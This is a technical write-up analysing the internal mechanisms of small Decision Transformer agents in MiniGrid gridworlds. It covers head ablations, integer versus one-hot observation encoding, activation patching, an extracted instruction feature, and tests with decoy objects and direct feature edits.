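Both heads seem to discourage an action at some RTGs without encouraging it at others. Head 0 helps to keep the agent out of the goal at RTGs of −1 and 0, but doesn't encourage it to enter at a positive RTG. Head 1 prevents collisions at RTGs of 0 and above, but doesn't encourage them at −1. The agent's tendency to move forward comes mostly from the observation embedding, which favours moving forward over turning right whenever the agent is not facing a wall. In Bloom's example with a wall to the agent's left, the observation alone strongly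 favoured moving forward, before any head had added information about the RTG.

The MLP layer tends to amplify what the heads write. When Bloom ablated either head, the MLP layer's contribution against moving forward also shrank. The probabilities in the table therefore combine a head's direct effect with its effect through the MLP layer.

This also complicates the third result. Bloom calls the MLP layer responsible for avoiding the goal from the left at an RTG of −1, because ablating the MLP layer removed that behaviour and ablating head 0 did not. But the agent enters the goal at an RTG of 0.90, and the MLP layer cannot read the RTG directly, so at least one head must be passing it information about the RTG. It could be head 1, or the two heads could be redundant. Ablating both heads together, or patching one head's output between runs with different RTGs, would help to settle this. Bloom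 listed activation patching and a direct check of how the heads and the MLP layer combine as future work.

The agent needs different components to avoid the same goal square from different sides. The goal is always in the same corner, which must be the bottom right if the agent can face it from above and from the left. MiniGrid shows the room from the agent's viewpoint, with straight ahead at the top, so the goal appears directly in front of the agent in both cases. But the adjoining wall is on the agent's left when it comes from above and on its right when it comes from the left. The network can treat these views as two unrelated patterns because nothing in the training data forced it to form a single rule about goals.

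Bloom connects this to a hypothesis from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a game-playing network. The hypothesis is that interpretable features arise only when the training data are diverse enough. In this task the goal is always green and always in the corner, and wall squares always adjoin other wall squares. Many cues therefore carry the same information, so it is hard to tell which one the model uses. Bloom proposes moving the goal and changing the colours in later experiments.

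The clean ablation results surprised both a commenter and Bloom, who saw no strong reason to expect such tidy localisation in larger models. The published cases are individual positions that Bloom came across while playing, with no count of how often each result holds across many positions. Bloom described the analysis as "proof of concept (and practice!)" and warned that any counterexamples might not have stood out. The 0.90 for head 1 is strong evidence about that position, but the general claim that head 1 handles obstacle avoidance depends on Bloom's experience with the app.

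### How integer codes shaped the response to walls

The agent sees a 7 by 7 grid of cells, and MiniGrid describes each cell with three integers: the object's type, its colour and whether a door is open. This task has no doors, so the third integer carries no information. Bloom fed the integers directly into the linear map that produces the observation embedding. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the codes, which are arbitrary labels. An empty cell is 1, a wall 2, a ball 6 and the goal 8; green is 1, blue 2 and grey 5.

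A linear map has only one weight for each number it receives, so it treats the labels as quantities. In the object channel, a ball contributes three-quarters as much as a goal. The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives every object type its own yes-or-no input and therefore its own weight. Bloom left it out for simplicity and noticed the consequences only well into the analysis.

For the cell directly ahead, Bloom measured how much each number affects the agent's preference for moving forward over turning right. The weight was 0.27 on the object code and −0.742 on the colour code.

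| Cell ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push towards forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

The embedding itself therefore responds strongly to walls, weakly favors moving toward the goal, and barely responds to obstacles. The response to walls is strong because they are grey, and grey has the code 5. A grey ball would give 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 5 = −2.09, so this part of the network should respond to it much more like a wall than like a blue ball, which would be easy to test. Bloom presented the calculation as a rough estimate. It covers only one of 49 cells, and other cells have weights large enough to matter.

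The integer coding is probably only part of the reason the agent avoids walls much more strongly than obstacles, though Bloom considers it the direct reason. If the two weights are $a$ on the object code and $-c$ on the colour code, a ball contributes $6a - 2c$ and the goal $8a - c$. Any $c$ between $3a$ and $8a$ would make the ball's contribution negative and the goal's positive, while a wall's would be strongly negative. The coding therefore allowed the embedding to learn these signs, but the learned ratio $c/a$, 0.742 / 0.27 = 2.75, is just below the range.

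The task gives a reason for the near-indifference. The agent should avoid walls at every RTG but hit obstacles when the RTG is −1. The observation embedding has no information about the RTG, so a strong fixed response to obstacles would be wrong at some RTGs. It therefore makes sense for the embedding to handle wall avoidance and the heads to handle obstacles.

### Obstacle avoidance through head 1

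Bloom traced one behaviour through the weights of a head, the avoidance of obstacles at a positive RTG. The explanation has four steps:

1. When the cell ahead is not empty, head 1's QK circuit lowers the attention score for the RTG token. The weights on the cell ahead are −0.244 for the object code and −0.217 for the colour code.
2. The head therefore takes less from the RTG token, which Bloom expects to favour moving forward.
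3. It takes more from the observation token. There the OV circuit lowers the forward logit when the object code ahead is high, with a weight of −0.864 on the object code and 0.168 on the colour code.
4. The MLP layer amplifies the result until it outweighs the push forward from the observation embedding.

As an invented example, suppose the head would contribute +1 to moving forward if it attended only to the RTG token. When the cell ahead is empty, the head places a weight of 0.8 on that token and the observation contributes nothing, so the total is +0.8. When a ball is ahead, the weight on the RTG token falls to 0.2 and the other 0.8 goes to the observation, which would now contribute −5 at full attention. The total is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8. Most of the change comes from the observation, whose contribution goes from 0 to −4, while the RTG token's contribution falls from +0.8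 to +0.2.

The second step has the weakest support. Bloom found that the RTG embedding has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction, and inferred that attending to the RTG token encourages the agent to move forward. But the head doesn't copy that embedding directly into the observation token's residual stream. The head first multiplies the embedding by the OV matrices, which can shrink it, turn it or reverse its sign. If they reversed its sign, attending to the RTG token would push against moving forward. Computing the relevant quantity, $m$ in the formula for the head, requires passing the RTG embedding through head 1's OV circuit. Bloom did this for the observation token, so the third step has better evidence. The ablation confirms that head 1 as a whole prevents collisions at 0.90, but it doesn't separate the push that the head removes from the one it adds.

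Applying the weights to all four types of cell shows what head 1 can and cannot distinguish.

| Cell ahead | Change in attention score for the RTG token | Change in forward logit at full attention to the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The OV circuit's output is almost the same for a wall as for an empty cell, which agrees with the finding that the observation embedding handles walls. The circuit gives obstacles a large negative value, as the explanation requires.

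The weights may also explain why head 1 stops preventing collisions at an RTG of −1, a case that Bloom's trace does not cover. One term in the attention score, $vR$ in the formula, is a product of the RTG and the observation. If the two QK weights belong to that term, their effect changes sign when the RTG does. At an RTG of −1, an obstacle would then increase attention to the RTG token, and the head would take less of the braking signal from the observation. This cannot be the whole mechanism, because the product is zero at an RTG of 0, where head 1 still prevents collisions.

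The last row of the table, where the agent enters the goal at an RTG of 0.90, is harder to explain. When the cell ahead holds a goal rather than a ball, its weights make head 1 attend more to the observation and make the head's output push harder against moving forward. The observation embedding favours the goal over the ball by only about 1.3, and the MLP layer tends to amplify the heads' output. Something outside these weights must make up the difference. It might be the walls around the goal's corner, which are always in view when the agent is about to enter, but Bloom did not trace this behaviour and remained unsure about some of the model's details.

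An earlier version of the model failed in this way, avoiding both the obstacles and the goal. Bloom blamed the integer codes and fixed the problem by training more often on the final steps of episodes, which include the recorded agent entering the goal. In later work, Bloom switched to one-hot coding. When Bloom repeated the gridworld study with a better encoding, the results were "mostly similar if a little easier to interpret". The broad division of labour therefore probably doesn't come from the integer codes alone, though the particular weights in these tables depend on them directly.

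## MemoryDT: how a requested return changes behaviour in a memory task

The obstacle-avoiding agent could choose every action from its current view and the RTG. Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, also needs information that was in view several steps earlier. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes how the model behaves under high and low requested returns and gives some early evidence about what happens inside it. Bloom had not worked out a complete circuit for any of this behaviour, and called most of the analysis "model psychology".

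### A turn that depends on three facts

Farama Foundation's *Memory* describes a task in which the agent starts in a small room containing an object, then walks down a narrow hallway to a split with an object at each end. It should go to the object that matches the one in the starting room. In Bloom's version the objects are a key and a ball, and episodes differ only in which object is in the starting room (the instruction) and which of the two targets is on the left. Reaching either target ends the episode. The reward for success follows the same formula as in the obstacle task, and the reward for reaching the wrong target or running out of time is 0.

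The shortest route takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn and another step forward. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, give 0.892 as the highest possible return, which implies a limit of 50 steps, since $1 - 0.9 \times 6/50 = 0.892$. The high target of 0.90 in Bloom's first write-up is therefore slightly above the maximum. The slowest success would have a return of 0.1, so no recorded return lies between 0 and 0.1.

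Bloom and Bailey describe the best policy as an exclusive-or of the instruction and the target positions. Changing the instruction or swapping the targets reverses the correct turn, but doing both leaves it unchanged. If the agent meets a requested return of 0 by walking to the wrong target, it has to turn the opposite way.

| Instruction | Target on the left | Turn for a high return | Turn for a return of 0 |
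|---|---|---|---|
| key | key | left | right |
| key | ball | right | left |
| ball | key | right | left |
| ball | ball | left | right |

Favouring left whenever the instruction is a key would help in half of the cases and hurt in the other half. Using only the targets or only the RTG would have the same problem, so the network has to combine all three inputs.

It also has to retrieve the instruction. At the start, the agent can see the instruction and both targets. By the time it reaches the split, the instruction is behind it, so the agent can retrieve it only by attending to an earlier observation.

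### The model and the recordings

MemoryDT has three layers, eight attention heads per layer, a residual stream of width 256 and over a million parameters. Its 26-token context covers nine time steps of three tokens each, minus the final action, which the model has yet to predict. The observations use one-hot encoding. Bloom would have preferred to omit layer normalisation and the smooth nonlinearity in the MLP layers, but they proved necessary, so logit contributions don't add up exactly, as they did in the one-layer model.

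The recorded agent was a convolutional network with a recurrent memory, a design from the BabyAI project on instruction-following in gridworlds. Bloom trained it with PPO until it reliably solved the task, then collected 24,000 episodes, one third at a sampling temperature of 1 and two thirds at a temperature of 5. Temperature $T$ divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p(a) \propto e^{\ell_a / T}$$

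Suppose the agent's preferred action leads each of the six others by 10 logits. The agent takes it 99.97 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but only 55 per cent at temperature 5. Bloom wanted the noisy episodes because they took the agent off its usual route and sometimes showed it recovering.

The six others include four actions with no use in this task: pick up, drop, toggle and done. The recorded agent took them occasionally even at temperature 1. Bloom attributes this to a bonus for varied actions in PPO training, since a useless action earned some of that bonus while reducing the reward very little. The agent took these actions much more often at temperature 5.

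### High and low requests

Bloom again controlled the agent from the keyboard while watching the model's action probabilities. Bloom could therefore move the agent into positions it would not reach by itself, which matters in a task with only four configurations.

When undisturbed, the model follows a fixed route with high confidence, walking to the end of the corridor, turning left or right, and stepping forward. The direction of the turn is the only real decision on the route. The model turns to the matching object at an RTG of 0.90, but at an RTG of 0 it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

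After the turn, the RTG seems to lose its influence. If the person at the keyboard turns the agent towards the target that the model did not favour, the model usually steps forward anyway. An ideal return-conditioned policy would never do this at an RTG of 0.90, because stepping forward to the wrong target always gives a return of 0, so $P(0.90 \mid s, \text{forward}) = 0$. The behaviour looks more like a memorised rule ("after turning at the split, go forward") than the output of a return predictor. Few recorded episodes with a high return can have passed through that position, so the training loss did little to discourage the rule.

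At an RTG of 0, the model also spreads its probability more widely across actions, especially once the agent has left the fixed route. It then gives some probability to useless actions such as "drop" and "done", which Bloom never saw it do at an RTG of 0.90.

The exception is when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the RTG is about 0.90. The model then gives left and right turns nearly equal probability at the split. If it always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view. A third right turn leaves it facing the key, which it reaches in eight steps instead of six, for a return of 0.856. In the same position with an RTG of 0, it turns right, towards the ball, with a probability of 88 per cent.

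Bloom calls this an apparent contradiction, because the model's behaviour at an RTG of 0 shows that it has enough information to tell which turn loses. Imitation might explain it. If the recorded agent tended to look back in this configuration, the successful episodes would include this behaviour and the model would copy it. Counting such episodes would test this. Bloom had planned a related check that would directly compare the two agents' action preferences. Bloom and Bailey later found that the exclusive-or rule does not always hold. Reversing the model's internal representation of the instruction often reverses the turn, but not at an RTG of 0.892 with the targets in an arrangement they label "Key-Ball", which is probably the one that prompts the look back.

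### Does the RTG request a result or identify an agent?

In the recordings, a low return usually comes from the noisy agent. The success rates in this example are invented, but the totals of 8,000 and 16,000 episodes are Bloom's.

| Recorded agent | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, 98 per cent successful | 7,840 | 160 |
| Temperature 5, 50 per cent successful | 8,000 | 8,000 |

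The noisy agent produces 98 per cent of the failures. The two agents produce almost equal numbers of successes, so it is hard to tell which agent a success came from. A return of exactly 0.892, however, probably came from the steady agent, because the noisy one would seldom take the shortest route. The RTG token therefore carries information about both the result of the episode and the agent that produced it. Bloom calls this "leakage" and notes that it is imperfect, since the noisy agent sometimes succeeds. When a reader asked why the RTG is not just another input token, Bloom agreed that it is one, but said it is unusually predictive because it comes from the rest of the recorded episode.

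At an RTG of 0, the network may therefore be choosing actions that lead to failure, or it may be imitating an agent with a high temperature. The diffuse preferences fit either explanation, but the wrong turn is better evidence of conditioning on the result, because temperature flattens an agent's preferences without changing their order. If the recorded agent prefers the correct turn at temperature 1, it still prefers it at temperature 5. A network that imitated the noisy agent and ignored the outcome would therefore turn correctly more often than not, whereas MemoryDT turns the wrong way.

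The history also helps identify the agent. Leaving the shortest route is a sign of high temperature, and Bloom observed that pushing the agent off course makes the model begin to imitate the noisier agent. A change in behaviour after a detour may therefore have little to do with the return still available.

New recordings could distinguish between the accounts, for example recordings of a second agent trained to walk competently to the wrong object and sampled at temperature 1. An RTG of 0 would then no longer imply noisy play, so any remaining diffuseness at 0 would need another explanation. With the existing recordings, a probe could test whether the network's activations differ between the two temperatures among episodes with the same return.

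### Attention at the split

The agent has taken four actions when it reaches the split. Bailey explained to a reader that the first four of the context's nine time steps are then padding, the fifth holds the starting observation ($O_5$), and the ninth holds the current one ($O_9$). The padding steps have blank observations but repeat the RTG. Since the RTG again stays constant, the same number appears nine times, and Bloom found this redundancy unhelpful for analysis.

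Bloom compared the attention pattern of one first-layer head at two RTGs.

| Tokens doing the reading | RTG 0.90 | RTG 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | read from $O_5$ | still read from $O_5$ |
| Actions | read from $O_5$ and earlier actions | those after $R_7$ read from $R_7$ |
| RTGs | do not read from $O_5$ | those after $R_7$ read from $R_7$ |

$R_7$ is the RTG token at the seventh time step. In the first layer, only its position can distinguish it from the other RTG tokens, because they all contain the same number. Bloom had theories about why the head singles it out but left them for a later write-up.

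Attention to $O_5$ makes sense because that is where the instruction is. Bloom suspected that attention between actions might help the model memorise sequences or identify the agent it is imitating. Earlier actions would help identify the agent because an unnecessary "toggle" is more likely at temperature 5.

The shift to $R_7$ is harder to connect with the turn. The model predicts its next action at $O_9$, an observation token, and in this head the observation tokens attend to $O_5$ for both requested returns. The shift occurs at other tokens, so it can affect the turn only if a later head moves its result to $O_9$. An attention pattern alone cannot show whether that happens.

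### Patching the instruction and the RTG

Bloom ran two activation-patching experiments on the configuration that produces the look back. One changed the instruction from a key to a ball. The other changed the RTG at every position, because a sequence with mixed RTGs would have been unlike anything in the training data. Both used the left-minus-right logit difference and measured how much of its value in the original, or clean, run returned when Bloom patched one component in the altered, or corrupt, run:

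$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

The RTG labels in Bloom's write-up seem to be the wrong way round.

| Run | Logit difference | RTG as labelled | RTG that fits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, instruction is a key | −0.066 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Instruction changed to a ball | −8.275 | 0 | 0.90 |
| RTG changed, instruction is a key | −5.096 | 0.90 | 0 |

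A negative value means the model prefers turning right. At −0.066 it is almost evenly split, leaning very slightly right. Bloom elsewhere reports the same indecision at an RTG of about 0.90, where the first step of the look back is a right turn. At −5.096, right is about 163 times as likely as left, which fits the 88 per cent probability of turning right reported for an RTG of 0. Left would then have a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and the five other actions would share roughly 11 per cent, in line with the diffuse preferences. The model also strongly prefers the right in the ball experiment. Bloom reads this as deliberate failure at an RTG of 0, but the ball is on the right, so turning right succeeds when the instruction is a ball.

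The instruction experiment gave the clearer result. Information about the instruction started at $O_5$, the only observation that showed it, and moved immediately to $O_9$, where the model chooses its turn. This is consistent with the first-layer head's attention pattern.

In the RTG experiment, Bloom saw what looked like a gathering of information that led to the MLP layer in layer 1, whose output restored 0.87 of the difference. Bloom numbers the layers from 0, so this is the middle one. The gap between the runs is $-0.066 - (-5.096) = 5.03$, and restoring 0.87 of it gives

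$$-5.096 + 0.87 \times 5.03 = -0.72$$

Right is now only about twice as likely as left. If the labels are reversed, inserting activations from a high-return run into a zero-return run removed most of the model's strong preference for the wrong turn.

Yet the output of the next MLP layer, the last in the model, restored nothing. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether there was a mistake, but it could also occur without one. The middle MLP layer's output can affect the model's choice directly or through the last layer's attention heads. The final MLP layer would restore nothing if its own contribution to the left-right choice were the same under both RTGs.

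That would still be surprising given another of Bloom's measurements. Congruence, which Joseph Miller and Clement Neo had used on GPT-2, compares what an MLP neuron writes with the vector for an output. In MemoryDT, the number of neurons strongly aligned with left, right or forward increases from layer to layer, so the last MLP layer is well placed to influence the turn, even if it does not transmit the effect of the RTG here. Bloom planned to use path patching, which restores a component's effect along only one chosen route and could show where the middle layer's output goes.

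The result may not carry over to the other three configurations. In this one, the clean behaviour is hesitation before a look back, so the patch restores hesitation rather than a confident correct turn. A right turn is also ambiguous, since it can begin either a look back or a walk to the wrong target. Repeating the experiment where the model turns left for one requested return and right for the other would give a clearer test.

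Five months after the first write-up, Bloom and Bailey still listed the circuits and how the model conditions on the RTG as future work. They mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of RTG, but they gave no details and do not appear to have published them since. Such ranges would fit the recordings, in which failures return exactly 0 and successes at least 0.1. Raising the RTG in small steps from 0 to 0.892 would show whether the preference for a turn changes gradually or jumps at particular values. If it jumps, patching on either side of the jump could locate the component responsible.

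## MemoryDT: finding and reversing the feature that stores the instruction

Bloom's patching experiment traced the instruction from MemoryDT's first observation to the token where the model chooses its turn, but it did not explain how the first observation represents the instruction, which is either a key or a ball. In October 2023, Bloom and Bailey found a direction in the model's input vectors along which a key and a ball have opposite signs. They used it to predict which extra objects would make the model act on the wrong instruction, and most predictions held. They did not find the circuit that reads the direction.

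### An observation as a sum of vectors

MemoryDT's one-hot encoding describes each cell of the 7 by 7 view with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as "key", "ball" or "green". That makes 980 possible items, and each has its own learned vector of length 256. "Key at (2,6)" means a key in column 2 and row 6, counting from 0 at the top left. The agent always occupies (3,6), the middle of the bottom row, and faces up the grid. The observation's embedding is the sum of the vectors for all items present:

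$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here $f_{i,j,c}$ is the vector for fact $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $I(i,j,c)$ is 1 if that fact is true and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the encoding marks a key in one cell as similar to a key in another, and no single item means "the instruction is a key". If the model uses such a concept, it has to learn it from the recordings.

Because the correct turn is an exclusive-or, no linear readout of the first frame can compute it. Write that frame as a fixed background plus an instruction vector (key $K$ or ball $B$) and a layout vector (key on the left, 1, or ball on the left, 2). Let $s$ be any linear score that is positive for a left turn and negative for a right turn. A high return requires

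$$s(K,1) > 0,\quad s(B,2) > 0,\quad s(K,2) < 0,\quad s(B,1) < 0$$

But each instruction and each layout appears once in $s(K,1) + s(B,2)$ and once in $s(K,2) + s(B,1)$, so the two sums are equal and can't have the opposite signs required. The model can store the instruction and the layout as directions in the first embedding, but a later nonlinear step must therefore combine them.

### Items that mean the same thing from different viewpoints

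Bloom and Bailey first looked at the lengths of the learned vectors. All started with a length of about 0.32, and some grew during training. The longest tended to be those for keys, balls and other items likely to matter, such as the ball at (2,6), where the agent sees the instruction at the start. Some long vectors were odd, such as the one for a ball at (0,6), where a ball should appear only if the agent has moved it.

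They then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Many vectors, mostly short ones that training had barely changed, resembled no others. Among the rest, the vectors for a key and a ball at the same position tended to point in opposite directions, while those for items that occur together tended to point the same way. For example, the vectors for the key at (1,2) and the ball at (5,2) are similar because the two objects together form one of the two target layouts, as the agent sees it from the start.

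A clustering algorithm also grouped items that never occur together, putting keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) in one cluster. This makes sense because the instruction starts one cell to the agent's left, and its position in the view changes as the agent walks and turns.

| Where the agent is | Where it sees the instruction |
|---|---|
| At the start | (2,6) |
| Two steps forward, then facing left | (1,5) |
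| Three steps forward, then facing left | (0,5) |
| Three steps forward, then facing back | (4,3) |
| Four steps forward, then facing back | (4,2) |

Bloom and Bailey list these positions for the start, early turns and the look back; the step counts follow from the geometry. A key at any of these positions means that the instruction is a key. The model had therefore learned to give similar vectors to different items that call for the same decision.

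The targets have two groups of their own, one for the view from the start, at (1,2) and (5,2), and one for the view from the end of the corridor, at (1,6) and (5,6). The second group is harder to use because the targets swap sides when the agent turns around at the end of the corridor, so a key at (1,6) can mean either layout. Later layers would also need the agent's direction to tell the two layouts apart.

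### Extracting the instruction direction

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Bloom and Bailey learned little from applying it to all the embeddings together, so they applied it to the instruction cluster alone.

The first component separated keys from balls, whatever their position, and explained about 60 per cent of the variance. The first two together explained 85.12 per cent. These figures may refer to slightly different sets of vectors. Bloom and Bailey name four positions, which would give eight vectors, but they report the 60 per cent figure for six.

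The first component's 60 per cent share of the variance means that the positions have much of a direction in common. Suppose instead that the key and the ball pointed in exactly opposite directions at each position, but each position used its own perpendicular direction. With vectors of equal length, the first component would then explain only a third of the variance for three positions and a quarter for four.

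Bloom and Bailey called this direction the instruction feature. They measured how strongly each key and ball vector points along it and arranged the results on the 7 by 7 grid. The feature appeared with varying strength at many positions where the agent might see the instruction. A key and a ball at the same position usually had similar strengths with opposite signs.

The second component has no such clear meaning. It seems to separate the starting view from the look back, but its sign reverses between keys and balls. It is also noticeable at (3,4), which this interpretation does not predict, and nearly absent at (4,3), where it should be present. The method could have missed a second meaningful feature, because principal components must be perpendicular even when the directions a network uses are not.

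For the targets, the first two components explained 83.69 per cent of the variance. One represents the layout as seen from the start, and the other represents it as seen from the end of the corridor. The model thus represents the instruction in largely the same direction across viewpoints, but uses two nearly separate directions for the targets. It also showed a faint trace of a common target feature, which Bloom and Bailey suspect longer training might have strengthened.

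### What opposite pairs show about superposition

One dimension can represent two items in opposite directions. A key contributes a positive amount and a ball a negative amount, and they never interfere within a cell because a cell cannot hold both. Bloom and Bailey compare the target vectors to isotropic superposition, in which unrelated features are spread as far apart as possible. The instruction vectors look more like anisotropic superposition, in which features that call for similar outputs cluster together.

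Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If "key at (2,6)" and "ball at (2,6)" are two features, the model stores both in one dimension. But if the feature is the instruction, which has only two possible values, one signed direction is the natural way to store it.

The learned geometry seems to reflect which items exclude each other and which lead to the same action, more than a need to fit many items into few dimensions. The 980 items outnumber the 256 dimensions, but few of the items matter in this task. In a later progress report on Manifund, a platform for funding research, Bloom wrote that the model had "extensive superposition despite lots of capacity" and that his earlier intuitions about this had been somewhat flawed.

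### Testing the feature with decoy objects

The analysis so far is descriptive, and it started from a set of keys and balls that the researchers chose, so finding a component that separates keys from balls is not surprising. Bloom and Bailey still needed to show that the model uses this component. They predicted that if the instruction is a key, adding balls at (0,5) and (4,2) to the first frame should make the model act as though the instruction were a ball. The agent could never see the instruction at all three positions at once, but the encoding would add the vectors anyway.

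They tested this at the split, after four steps forward, with both instructions, both target layouts and requested returns of 0 and 0.892. For each of the eight combinations, they compared five versions of the first frame. Actually swapping the instruction changes the left-minus-right logit difference, and they scored each edit by the fraction of that change it produced, much as Bloom had scored patches. The invented feature values in the table assume that a key contributes +1 and a ball −1 at every position.

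| First frame, when the instruction is a key | Feature value | Share expected if effects add | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | 0 | 0 by definition |
| Key replaced by a ball | −1 | 1 | 1 by definition |
| One decoy ball added | 0 | 0.5 | about half in roughly half the cases, negligible in some others |
| Two decoy balls added | −1 | 1 | mostly 0.80 to 0.90, at best 0.92 |

The list of edits gives one decoy's position as (2,4), but the prediction and the results give it as (4,2). The position (4,2) is almost certainly right, because the instruction appears there during a look back and (2,4) is not in the instruction cluster.

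Two decoys therefore had nearly the same effect as a real change of instruction, even though the original object was still in view. They fell short partly because they moved the feature less than the real swap did. The swap removes the key's contribution and adds the ball's, so the decoys have to match the combined effect of both changes.

Single decoys were less predictable. With a ball as the instruction, the "Ball-Key" layout and a requested return of 0, Bloom and Bailey report an effect of 0.43 for a decoy key at (0,5) and 0.03 for one at (4,2). The encoding is a sum, so the contributions of two decoys to the feature always add exactly. If their effects on the logits don't add, the cause must be in later layers. If those layers respond to the feature only above a threshold, that would explain much of the unevenness, because a weak decoy could do almost nothing alone but still help push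 the feature past the threshold when combined with another.

The five frames did not include a control with a decoy at a position where the feature is close to zero. If adding a ball there left the turn unchanged, that would rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar object disturbs the model in a similar way.

Adding a decoy's vector to the first observation is also a simple form of steering, applied at the input instead of in a later layer. Bloom and Bailey suggest this may explain why, in language models, adding the difference between two activations steers better than adding a single activation. In both cases, the addition has to overcome an opposing feature that is already present.

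### Editing the feature directly

A decoy's vector contains more than the instruction feature, so the decoy could work through something else. To check this, Bloom and Bailey changed the feature by itself, much as other researchers have edited goal representations in maze-solving models. If $v$ is the instruction direction, scaled to length 1, an edit of this kind sets the feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone:

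$$O' = O + (\alpha - O \cdot v)\,v$$

They plotted the left-minus-right logit difference against the feature's value and compared the curves from editing the feature directly with those from the decoy frames. The shapes were very similar, and the curves from direct editing were clearer. Changing the feature's sign often reversed which turn had the higher logit.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Bloom and Bailey's conclusion that the feature entirely explains the decoys' effect. Direct editing shows that changing the feature is enough to change the turn, and the matching curves make it likely that the decoys work the same way. To show that the decoys don't also affect the turn through something else, one could add them and then reset the feature to its original value. If the model went back to its original turn, nothing else in the decoys' vectors would matter much.

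### Where the exclusive-or fails

MemoryDT does not fully implement the exclusive-or. Changing the sign of the feature fails to reverse the action with the "Key-Ball" layout and a requested return of 0.892, probably the configuration that prompts the look back. Bloom's patching figures for the look back, from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, suggest why. The left-minus-right difference went from −0.066 with a key as the instruction to −8.275 with a ball, and both values favour turning right. If two decoys achieved 0.85 of that change, the difference would be

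$$-0.066 - 0.85 \times 8.209 = -7.04$$

The edit would get a high score without reversing the turn, so the feature may be working normally in this configuration. The model departs from the exclusive-or because it only weakly favors one turn when the instruction is a key. The calculation also shows that the share alone can mislead, so the raw logits are needed to tell whether an edit changed the action.

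The relation between the feature and the logits also varied. It was almost S-shaped when the instruction was a ball, the layout was "Ball-Key" and the requested return was 0.892. It may have been linear when the instruction was a key, the layout was "Key-Ball" and the requested return was 0. Bloom and Bailey take this as a possible sign of different mechanisms. But one mechanism with an S-shaped response could produce both curves if the two setups covered different parts of its range, because part of an S-shaped curve looks straight.

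The larger gap is that the study treated the circuit that combines the instruction with the target layout and the requested return as a black box. Before publishing it, Bloom and Bailey had tried circuit-finding methods and obtained several negative results, which Bloom, in a report on Manifund, attributes partly to processing being spread over many components. The features they found are in the embedding, which the encoding makes linear by design. They did not explain the nonlinear step needed to compute the exclusive-or.

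Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar problem with small networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The team reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that networks with no hidden layer were fairly simple to analyze, but a single hidden layer made them hard to understand.

A known feature can also have unpredictable effects. In later work with Matthew Watkins, Bloom removed the representation of a letter from the language model GPT-J's token embeddings, and the model then predicted later letters of the same word. Bloom moved on to sparse autoencoders for language models, according to the same Manifund report. Bailey took a job at the UK government's AI task force, and credits Bloom with almost all of the MemoryDT analysis in a 2024 post, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*.

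### A second model and the cost of a simple strategy

The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings. Two decoys together came closer to the effect of a real swap than in the original model, and sometimes exceeded it. Single decoys again had uneven effects. In the "Ball-Key" case with a requested return of 0, the key at (0,5) again had more effect than the key at (4,2).

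Bloom and Bailey interpret the transfer as a sign that the decoys exploit a meaningful property of the data rather than an accident of one model's weights. This is plausible, but the test was easy. In the recordings, a ball at (0,5) normally indicates that the instruction is a ball, so any model that learns the task well is likely to learn that connection. Bloom and Bailey also acknowledge that the models are fairly similar. The transfer involved only the choice of decoy objects, so it is still unclear whether the second model stores the instruction along one shared direction. Repeating the extraction and the direct edit in that model would answer this. A model that encodes observations differently would be a harder test of the decoys.

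Bloom and Bailey also use the result to question an earlier claim that more interpretable networks are more robust to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool them), and vice versa. MemoryDT detects the instruction with an understandable strategy: it adds up the evidence from every position where the instruction could appear. This works in ordinary episodes because the agent sees the instruction from only one position at a time, but the decoys break that assumption. Bloom and Bailey argue that resisting the decoys would take more complicated circuits, which would be harder to interpret. They call their result weak support for the view that interpretability and robustness do not always increase together.

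The first half of this argument is persuasive. A model that relied only on (2,6) would ignore the decoys, but it could not use a look back, when the instruction appears at (4,2). To do both, it would have to work out its viewpoint and select which position to use. This computation is more complicated, though researchers might still find it easy to understand.

It is also debatable whether the model makes a mistake on these inputs. An adversarial change usually leaves the right answer the same, but the task never defines a right answer for a frame with a key and two balls in instruction positions, and two of the three objects do support choosing the ball. To give such frames a right answer, researchers could train another model on recordings with decoys, where only the object beside the starting position determines the reward. They could then compare how hard the two models are to interpret.

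## What control benchmarks show about the use of the return token

In Bloom's gridworlds, changing the requested return clearly changed what the agent did. It is less clear whether this holds for the Atari games and the robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine on which Chen and colleagues first tested the method. The evidence there comes from obtained returns, attention maps and redesigned networks, so it shows more about whether the RTG governs the action than about how it does so.

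### Requested and obtained returns

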